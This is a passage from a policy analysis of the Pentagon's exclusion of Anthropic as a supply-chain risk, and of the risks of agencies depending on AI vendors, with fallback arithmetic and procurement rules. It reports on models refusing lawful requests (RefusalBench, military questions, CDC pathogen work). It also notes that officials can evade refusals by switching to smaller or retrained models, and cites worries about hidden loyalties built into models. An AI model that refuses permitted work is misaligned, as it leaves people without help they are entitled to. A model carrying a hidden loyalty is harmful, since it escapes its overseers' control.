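Under the Act, the Pentagon also had to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Anthropic argued that the designation branded it a security threat, which ending the contract would not have done. The court replied that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have damaged the company's reputation as much. The court also noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion, according to the National Law Review. It accepted that Hegseth could choose a clean break over a slow review of each system that used Claude.

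Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She interpreted "otherwise manipulate" by the words around it, a standard way to read a list in a statute. Because those words include sabotage and malicious functions, she thought the phrase should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. In her view, the Act did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). She warned that the government could now designate any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

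The majority's strongest argument is that Congress wrote "any person" in one law and "an adversary" in the other. Henderson is more persuasive on the consequences, because other developers also train their models to decline some requests, and the majority's reading would make ChatGPT and Gemini manipulated products too. The National Law Review pointed out that the same reasoning could apply to a software company that cuts off customers who don't pay, because it can "deny" them the product. The government must still find in writing that an exclusion is necessary, but the court readily accepted that finding in this case, so the requirement may not limit future designations much.

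The majority said it did not dispute Lin's conclusions, because she was applying a different law. That explains the different rulings on the two definitions, but on the First Amendment the courts gave incompatible explanations of nearly the same decision. Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit found that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the government considered essential. The Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years, which supports the appeals court's explanation. Hegseth's post about "arrogance and betrayal" supports Lin's.

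On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

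Two days later the court had still not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected it to grant the rehearing, because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those three cases don't show how often the full court declines to step in. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, while civilian agencies can still buy it.

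### What contract terms can change

An "all lawful uses" term is effective at overriding a vendor's usage policy because both are contract language. Once the vendor has signed, lawyers and contracting officers no longer have to check the vendor's own list of banned uses, and work that people held back because they were unsure it was allowed can go ahead.

Filters are harder to control by contract because somebody has to change them. A contract can require a vendor to loosen a filter within a day or hand over the filter's settings, but the officer's request still fails until the vendor acts. An agency may also not know that a filter has weakened an answer unless the contract requires the vendor to disclose it.

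If a model has been trained to refuse certain requests, a contract can only require the vendor to supply a different model. Vendors can build one for a valuable enough customer, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. An agency could also make acceptance depend on a test. For example, it could write 500 lawful requests typical of its work and reject any model that refuses one. A model that refuses 0.6% of such requests would still have about a 5% chance of passing, since 0.994⁵⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. At 20,000 requests a day, that model would refuse about 120. To rule out refusal rates of 0.1% or higher with the same confidence, the agency would need about 3,000 test requests, and they would have to resemble what its staff actually ask.

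A contract can make withdrawal expensive for a vendor, but damages paid a year later won't help an agency process this month's claims. In its March draft, GSA asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days with a major new model before retiring the old one, which would help with planned changes. No vendor contract protects an agency if the president orders it to stop using the product.

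The word "lawful" causes a further difficulty, because a model often can't tell whether a request is lawful. Suppose an analyst asks for a timeline of one person's movements from phone records. The request may be legal only with a warrant, and the prompt doesn't show whether the analyst has one. If the model takes the analyst's word, it will sometimes help with illegal surveillance, and if it doesn't, it will refuse some legal work even if its vendor's contract forbids that.

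## Does buying from several vendors solve the problem, and at what cost?

No contract can make a model carry out a request its vendor trained it to decline, so an agency that needs the work done needs another model. The usual advice is to buy from several vendors, which can mean two policies. A government can split its functions among vendors, so that the benefits office uses Claude and the tax office uses Gemini. Or it can give each function a fallback, so that the benefits office uses Claude but can switch to Gemini the same day. Splitting limits the largest possible loss without changing the average loss, as the variance formula showed, while a fallback makes every loss less likely.

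### What a fallback is worth

Suppose again that each vendor has a 5% chance per year of a refusal that stops everything depending on it. A function with a fallback stops only if both of its vendors refuse. If the two are independent, the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, which is once in 400 years instead of once in 20. (This treats two refusals in the same year as simultaneous, so it overstates the risk somewhat.)

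A fallback is worth less if the two vendors tend to refuse together. For two events with the same probability p and a correlation r, the chance that both happen is:

p² + r × p(1 − p)

If the two vendors' refusals have a correlation of 0.3, the chance that both refuse is 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475 = 0.01675, or about 1.7%. Once the main vendor has refused, the fallback has about a one-in-three chance of refusing too (0.01675 ÷ 0.05). Adding the fallback still cuts the original risk to about a third, compared with a twentieth if the vendors' refusals were independent.

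The table compares four policies for a government with 100 equally important functions. In the last row, vendor A's functions fall back on B, B's on C, C's on D and D's on A. The last two columns assume that the correlation of 0.3 comes entirely from shared events that stop every vendor at once. Such an event has about a 1.55% chance each year, and each vendor has a further 3.5% chance of stopping independently.

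| Policy | Average loss, independent | Chance of losing more than half, independent | Average loss, correlated | Chance of losing more than half, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor, no fallback | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Four equal vendors, no fallback | 5% | 0.05% | 5% | 1.6% |
| One vendor, with a second as fallback | 0.25% | 0.25% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Four equal vendors, each with a fallback | 0.25% | 0.0006% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

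If the vendors are independent, a government should adopt both policies. If they share a cause of failure, the fallback still cuts the average loss by two thirds, but also spreading the work over four vendors reduces the loss almost no further. Adding a third vendor behind the fallback would lower a function's risk only from 1.7% to about 1.6%. The money would be better spent on removing the shared cause.

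The 0.3 is an assumption. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about how alike models are can change drastically with the choice of baseline, the amount of agreement one would expect anyway. If two models both refuse to design a nerve agent, an agency learns very little about whether they would both refuse to process a disability claim.

Neglecting a fallback can raise risk as much as correlation between vendors does. If a fallback has only an 80% chance of working when an agency turns to it, perhaps because nobody has tested it, the function's risk is 0.05 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.95), or 1.2%, even if the vendors are independent.

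### What a working fallback needs

A fallback model needs security approval for the same data as the main model, and that approval can take longer than the emergency lasts. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award, and the model must still be connected to the agency's systems after that.

The instructions and data behind a tool also have to work with the new model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) is the best public account of such a move. It describes how Verint, whose software helps call-center staff answer questions, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint's software expects each answer in a fixed format. Two of OpenAI's open models could not produce that format reliably, so the team dropped them. Qwen3-32B, an open model from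 the Chinese company Alibaba, had the same trouble until the team added examples to the instructions, and it became the main replacement.

Verint's old instructions otherwise carried over surprisingly well, and neither manual nor automatic rewriting clearly improved on them. In *Prompt Migration* (2025), by contrast, instructions grew from a few lines to a page when the developers moved to newer models. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts down to the parts that mattered and then ran each shortened prompt on other models. One model's prompts worked on all five of the others, reproducing the original results about 97% of the time, but another model's prompt worked on none of them. An agency can't know whether its prompts will carry over until it tests them on the new model.

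Those trials have to use the agency's own tasks. Verint tested candidates on two public question sets and 51 questions of its own, but dropped one of the public sets because it contained too few wrong answers to calibrate the automatic scoring. On Verint's own questions, the old model replied that it didn't know 11.7% of the time, compared with 3.2% for Qwen3-32B. A benefits office would want to know whether a fallback that says it doesn't know less often is more capable or just more likely to guess.

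Tests go out of date too. Verint has had to replace a retiring model roughly every 12 months, and a new version from the same vendor can behave worse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) scored models on how well they separated risky biology requests from harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching the risky requests.

Regular use is the simplest way to keep a fallback working. An agency with 20,000 requests a day could send 5% of them to its second model. Staff would then see 1,000 answers a day from that model and would notice a broken format or a new refusal before they had to rely on it. Treasury's engineers practiced with other vendors' tools only because the president's ban forced them to switch.

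### What the White House requires on lock-in

The main federal rule is M-25-22, a memorandum titled *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. One of its aims is to avoid "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". It covers each stage of a purchase, and its firmest demands concern the contract itself:

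- **Before a purchase:** Agencies should ask vendors for clear licensing terms, open pricing, and data and models that the agency can move elsewhere.
- **In the contract:** Agencies must include terms that keep switching from becoming too expensive, such as rights to the code and models that the contractor produces for them.
- **During the contract:** Agencies must be able to test the system regularly, using their own data, which the vendor should not be able to see.
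- **At the end:** Agencies should settle with the vendor how they will keep and transfer their data.

The memorandum also encourages agencies to require a return to the previous version if a new one performs worse. If the new version has been trained to refuse a task, this may be the cheapest fallback, because the office already has instructions that work with the old version. This would not help if the vendor withdrew.

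M-25-22 does not require a second vendor or a tested fallback. It aims to make leaving a vendor affordable, which helps an agency with months to plan, but an office whose model has just stopped needs a substitute the same day. It also exempts national security systems, the intelligence agencies and common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text. It therefore did not cover the classified work in which the Pentagon depended on Claude.

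The rules apply to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, 180 days after the memorandum, and to renewals after that date. GSA had announced the first dollar deals for AI several weeks earlier. The memorandum suggests that agencies favor vendors without bulk pricing or exclusive discounts that concentrate spending on one company. Such deals are hard to reconcile with that advice, even one that charges a whole agency 47 cents with no minimum order.

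There is little evidence about compliance. Agencies had until December 29, 2025, to update their internal policies. GAO's April 2026 report is the most thorough outside check, but the 44 contracts and agreements it analyzed date from before the memorandum, so they can't show whether newer ones contain the terms. The memorandum calls for agencies to share contract language through a common repository. But GAO found that four large buyers, including the Pentagon and GSA itself, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. All four agreed to fix this.

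One of GAO's cases suggests that ready-made contracts can undermine the rules. To meet a deadline, officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract, but its terms didn't let them require the vendor to test the tool after purchase. More recently, the Department of Health and Human Services said that to continue its existing service, it needed to buy Claude without a competition. This was more than a year after the lock-in rules took effect, though the department may have complied with all of them.

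### Why separate vendors fail together

A shared cloud is the most obvious reason models from different vendors might fail together. The cloud host can have an outage, and it may also apply its own filters. Some of the refusals Weidener and colleagues counted came from the moderation layer of Amazon's Bedrock, not from the model. An office that switched vendors but stayed on the same cloud could run into the same filter.

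The government can also create a common cause of failure by giving every vendor the same contract terms. According to Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, the White House tells agencies to put standard requirements against what it calls "woke" AI into their language model contracts and, where practicable, to add them to existing contracts before renewing them. The rules also cover vendors that refuse to correct violations. If two vendors objected to the same clause, or broke it in the same way, an agency could lose its main model and its fallback in one dispute. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" could have had that effect, but only Anthropic is known to have held out.

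Vendors also build their models in similar ways, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests this may be why the models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. The mistakes of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies. A government that buys only the best models may therefore get less variety than its list of vendors suggests.

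Whether this extends to refusals depends on the request. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design prompts, and the share each model refused ranged from almost none to about 95%. The odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the rest. A scientist whose routine question Claude declined would have had a good chance of getting an answer from another vendor's model. The researchers also wrote 15 prompts that any well-designed model ought to refuse. The four Claude models, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 refused all of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of the time. Refusals by the leading vendors' models are nearly independent for routine questions and almost perfectly correlated for requests that should be refused, so a single figure such as 0.3 averages over very different cases.

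Military questions probably fall in between. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of models on military rules and doctrine, found that refusals were rare, at 1.1% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 1.7% for one of Alibaba's models. But they tended to cluster in high-stakes subjects, such as when troops may open fire and how they must treat detainees. If several vendors' models are cautious about the same subjects, a commander's backup model is least dependable on the questions where a refusal matters most.

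The US government can also stop every American vendor. This adds little risk for an American agency, which M-25-22 tells to maximize its use of AI developed in the United States, because the orders would come from its own president. To guard against such an order, a British department would need a model from another country, and that model's refusals might be quite different. Weidener and colleagues found that the country of origin didn't predict how often a model refused. Mistral Large 3, from France, refused only one of 75 attempts to get help with clearly harmful prompts, so a department that chose it to escape American control would also need its own safeguards.

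### What the extra vendors cost

Every added model needs its own approval, tests and instructions, and the same few people must do the work. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. An agency with three such people may be better off with one well-tested fallback than with four vendors it barely understands. Connecting several clouds adds more work. In a separate report on cloud purchasing, GAO found that large agencies using more than one provider had become more efficient but had new trouble making the systems work together.

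Security gets worse as an agency adds vendors. An agency with two vendors can withstand a refusal from one as long as the other still works, but a leak at either one harms it. The Federation of American Scientists warns that AI agents with access to sensitive data and the power to act create new openings for attackers. An agency that connects a second vendor's agent to its claims database gives attackers a second way in at all times, to guard against a refusal that may never happen.

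Splitting also gives some offices a weaker model than they could otherwise use. The gap may be small. On ARMOR's questions, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 each scored 95.4% and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 93.1%, a difference of 23 wrong answers per thousand. These are old models, and the gap may be larger on difficult coding or analysis. Fallbacks are preferable to splitting in this respect, because an office would use the weaker model only during a refusal instead of all the time.

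Buying from more vendors also makes disruptions more frequent, as the earlier example showed. Fallbacks make most of them brief, but someone still has to notice each one, switch the office over and explain to staff why the summaries look different.

### Whether a refusal should be easy to get around

Some refusals are justified, although the discussion so far has treated refusals as failures. A government that can switch vendors at once can get around justified refusals as easily as unjustified ones.

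The best case for worrying about this comes from recent work on how AI could help someone seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research group Forethought, notes that even dictators need soldiers, police and civil servants to carry out their orders, and some may refuse. Advanced AI systems loyal to one leader could replace them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes the same point about security forces, whose freedom to refuse certain orders is a check on the state. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korea in 2024, when some commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something much worse.

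Those refusals worked partly because the president had no substitute commanders ready to send. A government with four approved models and a practiced routine for switching between them would have substitutes ready. As AI takes over work that people could once refuse to do, refusal by a model or its vendor may be one of the few checks left, and a good fallback lets officials get around it in seconds. If each vendor has the even odds of refusing assumed earlier, an official with four vendors would find a willing one 94% of the time.

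Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several vendors because it fears that a company's leaders could build a hidden loyalty to themselves into their models. With a single supplier, that loyalty would reach every system. The same report recommends contracts that let companies veto particularly dangerous uses. The first recommendation weakens the second, because a vendor's veto means little if the buyer can take the same order to a competitor.

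Buying from several vendors could do more to block abusive orders if the government arranged the vendors differently. With a fallback, any one model can do the task. For a few dangerous tasks, the government could instead require two vendors' models to approve each order, an extension of Forethought's suggestion that rival systems monitor each other. With the same odds, an abusive order would get through 25% of the time instead of 94%. But lawful orders would stop whenever either vendor was unavailable, about 9.8% of the time in the running example (1 − 0.95²). A government might accept that for opening a mass surveillance program, but it would make no sense for summarizing disability claims.

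### Who should hold the veto

Critics of vendor vetoes reply that vendors aren't elected. After the August ruling for Anthropic, Thayer wrote that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but can't embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Some people who agree with Anthropic's limits make a similar argument. The Tech Policy Press article that called the limits "reverse regulation" supported their substance and described the Pentagon's designation of the company as a "brazen abuse of power".

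A company's motives may also be bad. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that companies could direct AI agents to enforce some laws and ignore others to suit their business, and it warns of the same danger from authoritarian governments that use AI against dissent. Even a well-meaning company may refuse legitimate requests. The Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) argues that built-in restrictions lack context, so they obstruct people with good reasons to study pathogens, such as staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It still says Anthropic was justified in refusing the Pentagon a blank check.

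The reply is strongest when an order is lawful and public, because voters can punish a government for a bad policy but can't vote out a vendor. It is much weaker when the order is unlawful or secret, because then the accountable officials are the ones who need checking. Thayer's defense partly reflects this, since it covers only "lawful operations". Legislatures are supposed to provide that check, but Forethought points out that they often lack access to military and intelligence work.

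A vendor may not know how the government is using its model. According to Forethought, government contracts often bar companies from keeping any record of how officials use their models, and Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. A vendor in that position can forbid broad categories of work in advance, but it can't recognize a particular order that it should refuse. A South Korean commander, by contrast, knew exactly what the order was and where the troops would go.

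The Anthropic dispute is only a limited test of either argument. The company's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from getting models on more permissive terms, and OpenAI signed its classified agreement on the day of the ban. Tech Policy Press' *Defining Moral Reasoning as Supply Chain Risk Threatens America's AI Advantage* says few people would have been surprised if the Pentagon had simply changed vendors. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon then used another model for either purpose Anthropic had ruled out, so it is impossible to say whether the refusal prevented anything. Forethought does credit the dispute with putting autonomous weapons and surveillance on the agenda in Congress. A vendor can draw that kind of attention without being the only supplier, as long as it can speak publicly.

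A monopoly would make a vendor's refusal a stronger check on government, but that check would depend on one company's leaders, who might be corrupt, afraid of losing the contract, or wrong. Keeping a benefits office dependent on one vendor would not help prevent a coup. The worry that a government could switch vendors to get around a refusal applies mainly to force, surveillance and punishment, which are a small part of what governments use these models for.

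Forethought's proposals for that part would make some refusals common to all vendors. Legislatures could require government AI to follow the law over its user's instructions, or at least to refuse to help overthrow the constitutional order. An official who switched models would then meet the same refusal, and the refusal's authority would come from public law. Models refused RefusalBench's harmful prompts almost unanimously, which suggests that vendors can converge on a few clear cases.

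That protection already has gaps. GPT-5.4 Mini refused the same harmful prompts only 11% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 45%, so an official could get around a refusal by picking a smaller model from the same company. An agency with its own copy of an open model could retrain it to comply. A leader bent on seizing power could also try to have the rules repealed, and Forethought admits that this could remove many of the safeguards it proposes. It also suggests that researchers at the leading companies individually pledge to boycott certain uses. A government would find these pledges harder to cancel, but the researchers would be no more accountable to voters than Anthropic is.
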